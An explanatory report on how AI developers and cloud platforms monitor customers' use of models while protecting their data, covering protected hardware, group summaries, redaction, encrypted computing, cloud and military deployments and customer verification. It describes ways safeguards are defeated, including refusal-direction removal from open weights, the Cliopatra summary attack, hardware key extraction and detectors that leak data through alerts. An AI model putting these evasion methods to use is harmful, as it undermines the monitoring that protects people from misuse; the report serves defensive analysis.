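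5. The model and the real-time classifier read the file inside the protected environment, and the program encrypts the answer before it leaves.

A key service can apply the same test to stored records. The service holds the decryption key and releases it only to a program with an approved measurement, so the bank could approve one version of the monitoring software and nothing else. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that anyone who can edit the service's rules can approve their own program. If the cloud platform runs the key service, the platform could bypass the rules.

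Because a measurement doesn't show what a program does, the bank, or someone it trusts, has to read the source code and then confirm that the running program came from that code. The surest way to confirm this is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same code gets an identical program. If only the developer can compile the code, the developer could add a hidden function that copies the text out.

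*Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu et al., 2024) reports a slowdown of less than 7% for most typical requests to language models, and almost none for larger models and longer texts. The delay came mainly from moving encrypted data between the main processor and the graphics chip. Today's strongest models are much larger than those tested and spread their work over many chips. Pattern Labs and Anthropic left the links between chips out of their design paper, so the result may not carry over to these models.

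### Systems already in use

Apple and Google have built consumer services on these principles. In 2024 Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute for requests too demanding for a phone. The service at first ran only on Apple's own chips. In June 2026 Apple extended it to Google's data centres, using protected Intel processors and NVIDIA graphics chips, according to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes Google's version, which runs Gemini models on AMD processors and Google's own AI chips.

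The services differ in who checks the evidence. Google's servers check one another against reference values that Google holds internally. At launch, Google published fingerprints of its programs and hired an outside auditor, and it planned to let experts inspect the attestation evidence later. The auditor, NCC Group, found a timing weakness that could sometimes have revealed who had sent a request. Google judged the risk to be low. Apple promises to publish all its programs and give security researchers access to live machines. The developer Cohere has an independent Intel service check the evidence for its encrypted product, according to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*. A bank would want an independent check like this one, or to do the check itself.

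Neither consumer design suits misuse monitoring as it stands. Google discards the text when a session ends and strips out the user's identity before a request reaches the model. An outside company relays the traffic to hide the user's network address. Apple likewise requires that its servers retain nothing and that nobody can single out a user. These features protect people well, but they remove the record of past requests and the means of linking them, both of which pattern detection needs. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, reverse-engineered the part of Apple's system that runs on its devices and queried the model in ways Apple had not intended to allow. Someone with worse motives could do the same, and a series of such requests would be hard to notice.

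A system for businesses can use the same protected hardware but keep encrypted records instead of discarding them. A measured program would decrypt a customer's recent records together. The LessWrong essay *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* argues that neither the provider nor a subpoena can reach users' queries in private AI clouds. That holds for text the system discards, but if a customer stores 30 days of text for monitoring, a court can still order the customer to hand it over.

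OpenAI began testing confidential computing with a few business customers on 25 November 2026. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that prompts and answers stay encrypted while isolated hardware processes them, and that customers can verify the isolation. OpenAI is still adding hardware for a wider release and has not said when the service will open to everyone.

### Summaries of large groups

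A developer can learn how people generally misuse its models without seeing individual requests. Anthropic described an early system for this, Clio, in December 2024. A model reads each conversation and writes a short description that leaves out personal details. Software groups similar descriptions, and a model writes a title and summary for each group. Clio then discards groups with too few conversations or accounts, and another model checks the remaining summaries for private details. An analyst might see that thousands of conversations were about writing job applications, without seeing any of them. Anthropic estimated the cost at about $49 per 100,000 conversations.

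Clio helped to find misuse by revealing a network of accounts that used similar prompts to produce spam for search engines, although no single conversation broke the rules. But Clio's models first had to process every conversation on Anthropic's systems, and staff then had to inspect the accounts directly. Clio hides text from analysts but still requires the developer to have a copy, so it doesn't help a customer that wants the developer to have none.

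Its protections are also rules of thumb, which a clever attacker can defeat. *Cliopatra* (2026) describes an attack that planted fake chats designed to draw a target's conversation into a group and its details into the group's summary. In tests on artificial medical chats, researchers who knew a patient's basic demographics and one symptom recovered the medical history in 39% of cases. The model that checked the summaries for private details missed major leaks.

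Later systems use differential privacy, which guarantees a mathematical limit on how much any one conversation can affect the published results. They do this by adding random noise to their counts. A number called epsilon sets the limit. With an epsilon of 1, adding or removing one conversation changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most *e*, about 2.7. For a simple count, this requires noise with a typical size of about 1.4, so a group of 5,000 conversations still appears as roughly 5,000, but the count doesn't reliably show whether any one conversation was included.

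*Urania* (2025), a paper by Google researchers, applies this approach to chatbot conversations. It uses noise to protect both the grouping and the keywords from which a model writes each summary. Google also computes some statistics about its own AI services inside protected hardware, using open-source software, so that it sees only the noisy totals. This combination gives stronger protection than Clio because outsiders can check the program and the guarantee does not depend on a model's judgement.

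The guarantee covers only the unit that the designer chose. Suppose a bank sends 10,000 exchanges in a day about one planned takeover. Noise that hides any single exchange would not hide all 10,000. To hide the whole bank at the same epsilon, the noise would have to be 10,000 times larger, typically about 14,000, which would also hide most other groups.

Summaries of large groups also can't catch a particular attacker. In the invented service with 100,000 honest accounts and 10 malicious ones, the malicious accounts form a small group, which Clio would discard and noise would hide. A developer can use summaries to notice a new kind of misuse once it is common, and then build a detector for it.

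### Removing personal details first

A customer can also remove names and other identifying details from a record before letting anyone inspect it. OpenAI's Privacy Filter is a small model for this that anyone can download and run on their own machines. It reads a text in one pass and masks eight kinds of detail: people's names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. OpenAI uses an adapted version in its own work.

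On a standard test, the filter found 98% of the personal details, and 94% of what it masked was in fact personal. If each of the bank's 10,000 daily exchanges held five personal details, a filter that missed 2% would leave about 1,000 exposed every day. The filter can do much worse on unfamiliar text. On one specialised test, its combined score for accuracy and completeness was 54%, rising to 96% after OpenAI trained it on a little similar data. OpenAI warns that the filter does not make text anonymous and recommends human review for legal, medical and financial work.

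Business secrets often aren't personal details. In OpenAI's example, the filter masks the people and the launch date in an email, but a reader still learns that a product launch is coming. None of the filter's eight categories covers a drug formula or the names of companies in a merger.

Redaction can also destroy the evidence. Stolen passwords, target web addresses and other people's account numbers are among the clearest signs of a break-in, and the filter removes all three. The customer's software could instead replace each detail with the same code every time it appears, so a detector could still identify 40 requests involving the same target. But the codes would link those requests to each other, and they would still be personal data under European law for anyone who could reasonably trace them back to people.

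### Computing on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it. The customer encrypts the prompt, the developer's machine runs the model on the encrypted text, and the customer decrypts the result. The customer therefore does not have to trust the hardware or its owner to keep the data private.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in 2025 that the method was not ready for the scale and speed that AI models need. It has improved since then but still needs to become much faster. *Cachemir* (2026) describes a system that takes just under 100 seconds to produce one token (a word or piece of a word) from a model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that make it up). At that rate, a 500-token answer would take about 14 hours. The largest models have up to a few trillion parameters, hundreds of times as many.

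Even with faster computers, the detector's result would still be encrypted under the customer's key, so the developer would learn it only if the customer decrypted it and reported it honestly. This would suit a bank looking for thieves in its own traffic, but a customer that was itself the wrongdoer could report that nothing had been found.

| Technique | What it hides, and from whom | Measured cost |
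|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing | Text during processing, from the cloud platform and the developer's staff | Under 7% slower for most requests, on smaller models |
| Large-group summaries | Individual conversations, from the people who read the summaries | About $49 per 100,000 conversations for Clio |
| Removing personal details | Names, numbers and passwords, from whoever reads the record | Misses about 2% on a standard test, more on unfamiliar text |
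| Computing on encrypted data | All text, from everyone without the customer's key | Nearly 100 seconds per token for a small model |

Confidential computing is the only one of the four that can now run a detector over the full text of a large customer's traffic at a reasonable price while hiding that text from the developer. The detector still has to send some information out to be useful.

### How much an alert gives away

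An alert that consists of one of 8 categories and one of 4 severity levels carries too little information for anyone to reconstruct a loan file from it. There are 8 × 4 = 32 possible alerts, and since 2⁵ = 32, an alert carries at most 5 bits on average. If nine alerts in ten were the same, say "cyber, low", and the rest were spread evenly over the other 31, the average would be about 1 bit.

Besides its label, an alert that arrives at once reveals when the activity happened. A day has 86,400 seconds, so a time stamp exact to the second could reveal up to 16 more bits, more than three times as much as the label. PSP has a similar small leak. According to Convective, OpenAI keeps an index of the records it has written to the customer's storage. The index holds none of the text, but it presumably shows how many records there are.

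Alerts also reveal more as they accumulate. A drug company whose biology alerts rise from 3 a month to 60 has probably started a new research programme, and a competitor would pay to know that. With 2,000 alerts a year, the labels alone could carry 10,000 bits, about as much as 200 words of ordinary text.

A detector designed to leak data could use those bits to encode part of a secret in its choice of category and severity. It would need only 52 alerts to leak a 256-bit encryption key. A simpler method is to aim a detector at one topic. If someone quietly added a rule that raised an alert whenever a prompt mentioned a certain company, the developer would need only one bit per request to learn the day the bank began working on that company's takeover.

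Customers can limit what the alerts reveal by contract and by design. Sending alerts once a day instead of immediately would remove most of the timing information, but it would also give a thief more time. The contract could also fix the list of categories and limit the number of alerts that reach the developer. With a limit of 20 alerts a month, the labels could carry at most 100 bits a month. The customer should get an exact copy of everything the developer receives, so it can notice when harmless requests begin to raise alerts.

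### What protected hardware cannot settle

The guarantee depends on the chips being secure. In *TEE.fail* (2025), researchers placed a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted the secret keys that Intel's processors use for attestation, so an attacker could make an unprotected machine pass for a protected one. They also recovered signing keys from software running inside the protected environment on AMD's processors. Neither company promises that these features will stop physical attacks. An attacker needs physical access to the server, which rules out most criminals but not the cloud platform, one of the parties confidential computing is supposed to protect the customer from.

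Apple's design for Google's data centres responds to this kind of risk. Apple keeps an append-only ledger of every Google machine in the service. For the parts most useful to an attacker, it also requires evidence rooted in hardware from at least two independent vendors, so an attacker with keys from one vendor's chips would still have to defeat another vendor's. Few AI customers could demand these protections from a cloud platform.

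Software updates cause a more ordinary problem, because every change to the detector changes its measurement. If the bank approves each version itself, a detector for a new attack has to wait for the bank's reviewers. If it accepts anything the developer signs, it is trusting the developer again. The bank must also withdraw approval from old versions, or an attacker could run one with a known flaw and use it to decrypt the records.

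Developers also have good reason to keep a detector secret, since an attacker who could study it would learn how to avoid it. In the Pattern Labs and Anthropic design, the protected program is a general loader whose code everyone may read, and the model arrives separately in encrypted form. If a developer loaded its detector the same way, the attestation would look the same whether the detector searched for bioweapons or for merger plans. To tell these apart, the customer would need the measurement to include a fingerprint of the detector. Even then, the customer would know only that the detector had not changed since someone the customer trusted examined it.

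No one at the developer can clear a false alarm, even though most alarms may be false, as in the earlier invented example. A second, more capable model could review flagged records inside the protected hardware, which would reduce false alarms without exposing any text. It would still make mistakes, and the developer would find them hard to correct without seeing examples. Google rules out human access to users' text even in an emergency. Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on this technology, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the challenges in the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*. I think appeals are the hardest of the three, because they matter most when the customer and the developer don't trust each other.

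### Proving that a check ran

Outsiders have the opposite worry, that a safety check a developer advertises is not running, as happened with Anthropic's bioweapon filters. Attestation can address this too. *Proof-of-Guardrail* (2026) describes a system in which an AI agent and a safety filter run together in protected hardware, and the hardware signs evidence that the filter ran before the answer went out. Any user can check the signature later, and the agent's instructions stay private. The filter has to be open source, and the evidence doesn't show whether it worked. A dishonest operator could still learn to trick it.

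An outside test of a secret detector could fill part of that gap. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes running a safety test on a model inside protected hardware, which signs the score together with a fingerprint of the model. The method hides the model from the testers and the test questions from the model's owner. A bank could learn from the same kind of test how often the detector catches simulated attacks and how often it raises alarms on harmless text about mergers.

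The other approach needs no trust in hardware. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove mathematically that they performed a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers in it. A developer could prove that a fixed classifier had judged a given text and let it through, while keeping the classifier private. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, proving which model produced an answer slows the model by several orders of magnitude. In *zkLLM* (2024), the proof for a model with 13 billion parameters took up to 15 minutes.

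Proving that the classifier ran on every exchange would be too expensive, but checking a random sample may be enough. Suppose a classifier was off for 1% of a developer's traffic. If an outside body picked 500 exchanges at random and demanded a proof for each, the chance that it would miss all the unclassified traffic would be 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1%. The outside body would have to pick the exchanges while the developer still had the text, which would soon be deleted under zero data retention (ZDR). It would also need a complete list of exchanges to sample from, or the developer could leave out the traffic on which the classifier was off.

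## Models on cloud platforms, closed networks and customers' own machines

Misuse monitoring has to run on the machine that runs the model, and that machine often belongs to a cloud platform or the customer. Cloud companies had established norms for monitoring customers long before they sold AI models, which helps explain why customers reacted so strongly to the 30-day rule.

### How cloud companies handled misuse before AI

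A business that rents servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft accepts a contract that bans harmful uses such as spam and attacks on other computers. The cloud company then mostly waits for outward signs of trouble, such as complaints from victims or a server sending a flood of connections to one target. It can notice and respond to these signs without opening the customer's files. AWS typically forwards a complaint to the customer, asks for an answer within about a day, and may suspend a customer that doesn't reply.

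The contracts also bar staff from looking at customers' data except to provide the service or obey the law. With Google Cloud's Access Approval or Microsoft's Customer Lockbox, an employee who needs to see a customer's data, usually to fix a fault, has to wait until the customer agrees. AWS built the machines behind its main computing service so that its own operators cannot log in to them.

In August 2025 the Guardian and its partners reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was keeping recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft investigated without reading the stored data. It reviewed its own business records, including emails and figures on how much storage the customer used, and in September it switched off some of the unit's services. The records gave Microsoft enough evidence to act, but only after journalists had told it where to look.

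Outward signs of misuse are less useful when the cloud company supplies an AI model. A customer can copy out a phishing email or attack code that the model wrote and use it from a different computer. The cloud company's network then carries nothing suspicious, and the victim can't tell which model wrote the email. Microsoft still starts with a contract, here a code of conduct that bans any use of its AI services that can harm people, organisations or society, but enforcing the ban requires some knowledge of what the model wrote.

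AWS now says that Bedrock follows the old custom of "zero operator access", except for abuse checks for particular AI models and a search for images of child sexual abuse.

### The duty to report child abuse

US law treats child sexual abuse material differently from other harmful content. Under 18 U.S.C. § 2258A, an online service that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). A large service that knowingly and wilfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 for a first offence. Since 2024, services must also preserve the contents of each report for a year. But the law expressly does not require them to monitor customers or search customers' files, so a company that does not look for this material may never have anything to report.

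Many large services search anyway, mostly by hash matching. Software computes a fingerprint of each uploaded image and compares it with the fingerprints of known abuse images. This happens when the image arrives, so it doesn't require the service to retain data, although a match triggers one of the standing exceptions to zero data retention (ZDR).

Anthropic sent NCMEC 15,079 reports between January and June 2026. Hash matching produced 12,614 of them, or 84%. A classifier that looks for abuse images not yet on any list produced 2,018. Another 193 concerned grooming, trafficking or an immediate risk to a child. Anthropic's published categories do not account for the remaining 254.

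Anthropic says it uses hash matching on its "first-party services", meaning those it runs itself. Its total is therefore weak evidence of what people upload to Claude through a cloud platform. On Bedrock, AWS checks images with its own software, may store and review a flagged image, and may file its own report.

### Two products on one cloud

Even on the same cloud, the company that holds a customer's records can depend on the service. AWS offers Fable 5.1 through Amazon Bedrock and Claude Platform on AWS (AWS, 2026). On Bedrock, AWS is the data processor and keeps the text, while on Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic is the processor and keeps the text as it would for a direct customer. Google Cloud also sells Claude in Google-managed and Anthropic-managed versions.

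A bank's lawyers who approve "Claude on AWS" have therefore approved two quite different arrangements. The choice between them can also matter to a hospital. If it chose Claude Platform on AWS, it would be without the contract it needs for US health records, because Anthropic does not offer that contract there.

### Amazon Bedrock

AWS lets customers choose how much storage to permit. At the strictest setting, AWS stores nothing and refuses any request to a model that requires storage. At the next, the customer accepts each model's own terms. A third setting, called "aws_review", lets AWS keep prompts and answers and have its staff read them. Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 work only at that level or above.

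Even when a customer permits storage, AWS stores data only for models that require it. If a bank allows review in a project and then sends a request there to Claude Opus 4.8, which doesn't require storage, AWS keeps nothing. This is better for the customer than Anthropic's own service, where turning on retention seems to affect a whole workspace. However, an account's setting applies to only one region, so a bank that forbids storage in Frankfurt must also forbid it separately in Stockholm.

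A company's central administrators can close that gap with a rule that applies to every account. They can ban storage, or allow storage and ban human review, in which case the Fable models stop working. Eligible customers can instead get ZDR on these models under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). AWS decides such requests account by account "in coordination with the model provider", so Anthropic probably learns which customers apply, even though it sees none of their text.

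### Did Bedrock data leave AWS?

Anthropic and AWS appear to contradict each other on whether Bedrock data leaves AWS. Anthropic's help page says that retained Bedrock data "stays in AWS", but when Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026, AWS told customers that "your data will leave AWS's data and security boundary."

When Fable 5 launched, AWS accepted only a setting that shared prompts and answers with Anthropic, as shown in a copy of the setting published by the security firm Securosis. By the launch of Fable 5.1 on 1 September, AWS had introduced review by its own staff and no longer required sharing. According to its current documentation, the new arrangement also applies to Fable 5, and the sharing setting, now labelled "legacy", no longer sends anything to a developer. Anthropic's help page gives 9 June as the start of its policy but also mentions Fable 5.1, so Anthropic must have revised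 the page after that date.

AWS says only that it does not share text "today". A customer that used Fable 5 on Bedrock in June, under the old setting, should assume that Anthropic received its text. The ordinary 30-day retention period ended long ago, but Anthropic may keep flagged text for up to two years, so a law firm that took part in the launch still has a reason to ask whether any of its text was kept.

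Customers objected to the sharing rule, and one German user called it "a deal breaker". Chris Farris, a researcher at Securosis, wrote that Bedrock's whole value lay in standing between customers and developers, according to InfoQ. AWS had also given security teams no warning. It recorded changes to the new data-sharing setting under a different label from other Bedrock activity, so a bank with alerts set only for the old label would not have noticed an engineer turning on sharing.

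Since AWS took over the review, its staff have had to judge flagged text from a model they did not build, which is a disadvantage for Anthropic.

### Google Cloud

For the Google-managed version of Claude, Google is the data processor and runs its own checks on the logs. Google's terms say that developers may also run automated tools on the logs. It is harder to determine what reaches Anthropic here than it was for AWS.

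Google Cloud describes a feature that sends logged prompts and answers to a developer's safety team in real time, in a form nobody can tamper with. Its policy page says customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 must turn this on because Anthropic requires it. Anthropic's help page, however, says the retained data "stays in GCP", Google's cloud. Google's page may be out of date, since it names only the June models when it states the requirement. It's also possible that the original stays with Google while Anthropic gets a copy.

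An administrator can check a project's current setting in Google's system, which lists Anthropic if data sharing is on. Google blocks sharing by default for any project inside a "service perimeter", a boundary that stops data from leaving a group of projects, and the customer has to file a support request to allow sharing. If Anthropic still requires sharing, Fable 5 would presumably be unavailable to these customers until then.

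One person with the right permission can accept the extra terms for a project, and Google treats that person as able to bind the company. Administrators who want lawyers to see the terms first can withhold the permission from engineers.

When customers buy OpenAI's strongest models through Google Cloud, Google keeps the logs in the United States, although it promises in its general policy for this class of models to store them in the region the customer chose. A European customer should get the storage location confirmed in writing.

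### Microsoft Foundry

Foundry sells both OpenAI's models and Claude, but under nearly opposite arrangements. For OpenAI's models, Microsoft is the data processor, checks for misuse itself and gives OpenAI no text. Microsoft says customers can apply to switch off storage for abuse monitoring only if they have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme. Some advanced models have stricter conditions. A small company that signs up with a credit card will probably not qualify.

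Even when Microsoft stops storing a customer's requests, its software may still examine them as they pass through. If it finds signs of severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft may limit the customer's access, or ask the customer to turn human review back on to avoid limits later. Microsoft acknowledges that detection may be less accurate without human review.

Customers who use Claude through Microsoft are billed by Microsoft but deal with Anthropic, which is the data processor. Microsoft's announcement stresses that processing takes place on Azure, but Anthropic's model list shows that this is true only of some Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models. Customers therefore cannot limit processing by Fable or Mythos to one part of the world. On Bedrock, by contrast, AWS offered Fable 5 from its Stockholm region on the first day.

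Anthropic also learns who the customer is, because Microsoft passes on contact details and the volume of use so that Anthropic can get in touch. If the bank in the earlier examples used Opus through Foundry with ZDR, Anthropic would still know the bank's name and roughly how much it used Claude.

| | Fable on Bedrock | Fable on Google Cloud (Google-managed) | OpenAI models on Foundry | Fable on Foundry |
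|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data processor | AWS | Google | Microsoft | Anthropic |
| Who looks for misuse | AWS | Google, and Anthropic where it receives the logs | Microsoft | Anthropic |
| Who can avoid storage | Customers eligible for EFS | Projects that Anthropic approves | Approved customers with a Microsoft account team or in an eligible programme | Customers that Anthropic approves |
| Text that reaches the developer | None | Logged text for Fable 5, by Google's policy; unclear for later versions | None | All |

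The developer can still get a model withdrawn, wherever the text goes. In response to the US government's order of 12 June 2026, Anthropic asked AWS to revoke every customer's access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, suspended Fable 5 in its programming assistant, Copilot, the same day (GitHub, 2026), so customers who had no account with Anthropic lost the model within hours.

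The real-time safeguards also apply when customers use the models through other companies' platforms. When a request to Fable on Amazon Bedrock looks like harmful work in cybersecurity or biology, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same underlying model, and AWS describes Mythos as the one that keeps its full abilities in those fields. Much of the difference between Fable, which Anthropic sells widely, and Mythos, which it limits to approved partners, therefore lies in programs that run around the model. Those programs offer no protection on a machine whose operator leaves them out.

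### Government and sovereign clouds

Governments often buy from separate regions of the big clouds, such as AWS GovCloud, which serves US public bodies and their contractors. GovCloud has tighter rules on who may run it, but it remains connected to AWS. When AWS made Fable 5.1 available there in September, the rules for Covered Models still applied (AWS, 2026). An agency that uses the model in GovCloud accepts the same storage and review as a private company.

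European "sovereign clouds" address a different concern, that the US government could read a European government's data or switch off its services. AWS opened its European Sovereign Cloud in the German state of Brandenburg in January 2026. Staff who live in the European Union run it through German companies, and AWS designed it to keep working if it lost its connection to the rest of Amazon. Its documentation has the same page on Bedrock abuse detection as AWS's documentation for other regions, with a warning that services may differ.

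This arrangement changes who the reviewers are and where they work, but the cloud company can still store and read text. Amazon owns the operating companies, so lawyers disagree about how much protection those companies give against an American court order.

France goes further with its SecNumCloud label, which limits how much of a cloud company non-Europeans may own. Many public bodies must look for the label when they handle sensitive data. S3NS, which the French defence firm Thales controls, obtained it in December 2025 for a cloud built on Google's technology. A French operator like S3NS could run misuse checks with its own staff and report to the developer only what its contract allowed. This would be close to what AWS does for Fable.

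SAP and OpenAI announced in September 2025 that they would offer OpenAI's models to German public bodies through Delos Cloud, an SAP company that uses Microsoft's Azure technology. This arrangement involves at least three companies besides the customer. Before an official pastes in a citizen's tax file, the ministry would want to know which of them stores prompts, which investigates alerts, and whether any of them could turn off the service.

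### Closed networks

A closed network has no connection that would let the developer see how its model is used. Military and intelligence agencies run their most secret work on such networks, and some banks and power companies have smaller ones. In May 2024 Microsoft put OpenAI's GPT-4 on a cloud with no internet connection for US intelligence agencies. Google began selling Gemini for customers' own data centres in 2025, including a version for machines with no outside connection.

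To put a model on a closed network, the developer or cloud company prepares a copy, the customer's security staff inspect it, and the host carries it in and installs it. New versions of the model and its classifiers take the same route, and no logs leave the network, so a new attack technique that Anthropic spotted on its own service in October might still work on the closed network until the next delivery.

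In early 2026, the US Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) and Anthropic gave unusually direct accounts of what a developer can do inside such a network, during a dispute over the use of Claude. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic insisted on its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The department argued in court that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation.

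Anthropic replied that it had no such power. In a sworn statement in March, Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector, said that Anthropic staff could not log in to the department's systems to alter or switch off the model. Ramasamy added that there was no remote kill switch, that updates needed the approval of the government and its cloud provider, and that Anthropic could not see what military users typed.

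If that was right, Anthropic had no technical means of checking the two limits it was fighting for. It would have had to rely on the model's refusals, the department's good faith and news reports. The limits still mattered as contract terms, because an official might hesitate to break them and a court could interpret them.

OpenAI described a stronger position when it announced its own agreement with the department at the end of February. The department would use OpenAI's models only through the cloud, not on devices in the field such as drones. OpenAI would run its own safety systems in the cloud, including classifiers it could update, and would involve employees with security clearances. It said this would let it check for itself that the department respected OpenAI's limits, and that it could end the contract if the department broke the terms.

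An employee with clearance inside the network can see things that Ramasamy said Anthropic could not. But some violations can't be detected from a single request, even by someone who can read it. A request to summarise 200 phone records looks the same whether an analyst has a warrant for one suspect or is working through a whole city's records. To tell these apart, OpenAI would need records of many requests and some knowledge of where the data came from. Ending a contract is also slower than switching off a model.

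Anthropic stressed how little it could do because it was defending itself against the charge that it could sabotage an operation, while OpenAI, criticized for signing, stressed how much power it had kept. Their networks may also have differed. In both accounts, what a developer can see on a classified network depends on what the government allows onto it.

A developer could keep a limited ability to cut off a disconnected customer by delivering the model encrypted, with a licence that expires. Protected hardware like that described earlier would release the decryption key only while the licence was valid. If the customer had to renew it every 90 days and the developer learned of serious misuse on a random day, the model would keep running for another 45 days on average. That is too slow to stop an attack, but it might be enough to end long-running abuse. A military customer would probably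 refuse, because a licence expiring in the middle of a war is what the Department of War said it feared.

### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, so that anyone can run the model on their own machines. Meta, the French company Mistral and the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek have done this, and so has OpenAI with its gpt-oss models. A customer that runs one of these models itself gets nearly all the data sovereignty it could want. Its prompts stay on its own machines, the developer has no logs for a foreign court to demand, and nobody can withdraw the model. The order of 12 June 2026 would not have interrupted a bank running its assistant this way.

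A developer keeps almost no control over a model once customers have downloaded its weights. It cannot see how the model is used or take a copy back. The model's refusals are also easy to remove. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) showed that 13 open chat models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, each represented refusal as a single direction in their internal activity. Erasing that direction from the weights made the models comply with harmful requests and did little damage to their other abilities. Anyone with the weights and some skill can do this and share the altered model for others to download.

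When customers run a model on their own machines, the developer can restrict its use only through a licence and must rely on complaints and outward signs to detect misuse, as cloud companies did before AI. Meta's terms for its Llama models banned military use. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military intelligence tool on a Llama model. Meta called the use unauthorised. It learned of the tool because the researchers had published papers about it, and it had no way to stop them.

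Other companies can still see signs of misuse. If someone runs a downloaded model on a rented server, the cloud company can act on complaints about attacks and close the account. A platform that offers the same model as a service has more control, but it may see little point in using that control, because anyone caught misusing the model could download it and carry on elsewhere. AWS keeps flagged traffic for most OpenAI models on Bedrock but exempts gpt-oss.

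Honest customers can rebuild some of the protection themselves. OpenAI has published classifier models, called gpt-oss-safeguard, that judge text against rules the user writes. A bank could run one beside its assistant, keep its own logs and check them for signs of stolen credentials or a rogue programmer. This would do much of what EFS does, but on a smaller budget and without knowledge of attacks on other companies.

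Some arrangements fall between downloading a model and using it as a service. Microsoft lets customers run some models from its catalogue on dedicated machines that the customers manage. It runs others itself and does not share prompts with the companies that made them. Cohere and Mistral sell models that businesses run in their own data centres under contract. The developer then knows who has the model and can refuse to supply the next version, whereas Meta could do neither in the case of the Chinese researchers.

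Anthropic requires data storage wherever it offers the Fable and Mythos models, so a bank that wants full control of its data has to choose a different model. A developer that let a customer run a disconnected copy of a model would be trusting that customer with the classifiers as well as the model.

The table runs from the developer's own service to downloaded weights. Each entry names who can still operate the safeguard.

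| Where the model runs | Trained refusals | Real-time classifiers | Cross-request monitoring | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service, with storage | Yes | Developer | Developer | Developer, at once |
| Developer's own service, with ZDR | Yes | Developer | Developer, from scores and account data only; fuller under EFS, on the customer's records | Developer, at once |
| Cloud platform runs the model and stores text (Fable on Bedrock) | Yes | Platform | Platform, for its own traffic | Platform, at the developer's request |
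| Cloud platform runs the model, storage off (OpenAI models on Azure) | Yes | Platform | Platform, with little to go on | Platform |
| Closed network with the developer's classifiers and cleared staff inside (OpenAI's account) | Yes | Developer, within the network | Possible for cleared staff, if the host keeps records | By ending the contract |
| Closed network without developer access (Anthropic's account) | Yes | Host, if it keeps them running | Host only | Host only, unless a licence expires |
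| Downloaded weights | Removable | User's choice | User's own logs | None for the developer; a cloud company can close a rented server |

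## Checking who the customer is

A developer that cannot see how a customer uses a model can still decide who gets the model and which safeguards to loosen. Suppose someone asks for code that exploits a flaw in a bank's payment software. The request looks the same whether it comes from a thief or from the bank's own red team, the staff who attack its systems to find weaknesses. Reading more requests would not settle who is asking, but knowing that the account belongs to the red team would help a great deal.

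The more a developer knows about a customer and its purpose, the less it has to learn from reading the customer's requests. So far, though, OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly used identity checks to decide which customers can use riskier capabilities, and they usually want to monitor those customers as well.

### The steps of an application

Suppose the bank's red team applies to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which loosens Claude's cybersecurity safeguards for people who do security work. An administrator first proves their own identity with a passport or other government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* rules out photocopies and digital IDs.

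OpenAI asks for much the same, and its *API Organization Verification* adds that one person can verify only one account or organisation. This makes it hard to open accounts in bulk. Under such a rule, the operators affiliated with Alibaba would have needed 3,500 people or convincing false identities.

The bank then gives its legal name, address and registration number, which OpenAI may compare with official business or tax records. A match shows that the company exists, but not how each employee uses the model. When OpenAI introduced the check in 2025, the analyst Litan told IT Brew that it verified organisations, not individual users (*OpenAI's API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts*, 2025).

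To establish its purpose, the red team then describes its work, names its leader and confirms that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It also needs proof of the bank's security programme, such as a current security certificate, and of the testers' skill, such as professional certifications or a redacted report. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, and a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

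A developer can't fully verify a customer's stated purpose, but it can make the statement binding. Under the terms of OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, a false or outdated application is a material breach of contract. OpenAI could then end the contract without proving that the customer tried to make a weapon.

If Anthropic approves the bank, it assigns the bank an access tier. The bank's administrator must then turn on access for particular people, so approval alone does not loosen the safeguards for the loan officers.

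After that, the developers rely heavily on customers to report problems. OpenAI requires biology customers to notify it of material changes, supply further documents on request and report misuse of their access within 24 hours. Neither company's published conditions set a date for customers to prove their identity again. A firm that changed owners might therefore keep its access until it reported the sale or the developer noticed.

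Anthropic may also withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies, and OpenAI may suspend biology access without a refund.

### Who gets which abilities

OpenAI calls its cybersecurity access programme Daybreak. The table compares its levels with Anthropic's.

| Access level | Who can apply | What it opens |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that a flaw is real |
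| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users, after a review with the US government | Tests of critical systems such as power grids and payment networks between banks |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on some general models |
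| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on the newest general models, and the specialist model GPT-5.6 Cyber |
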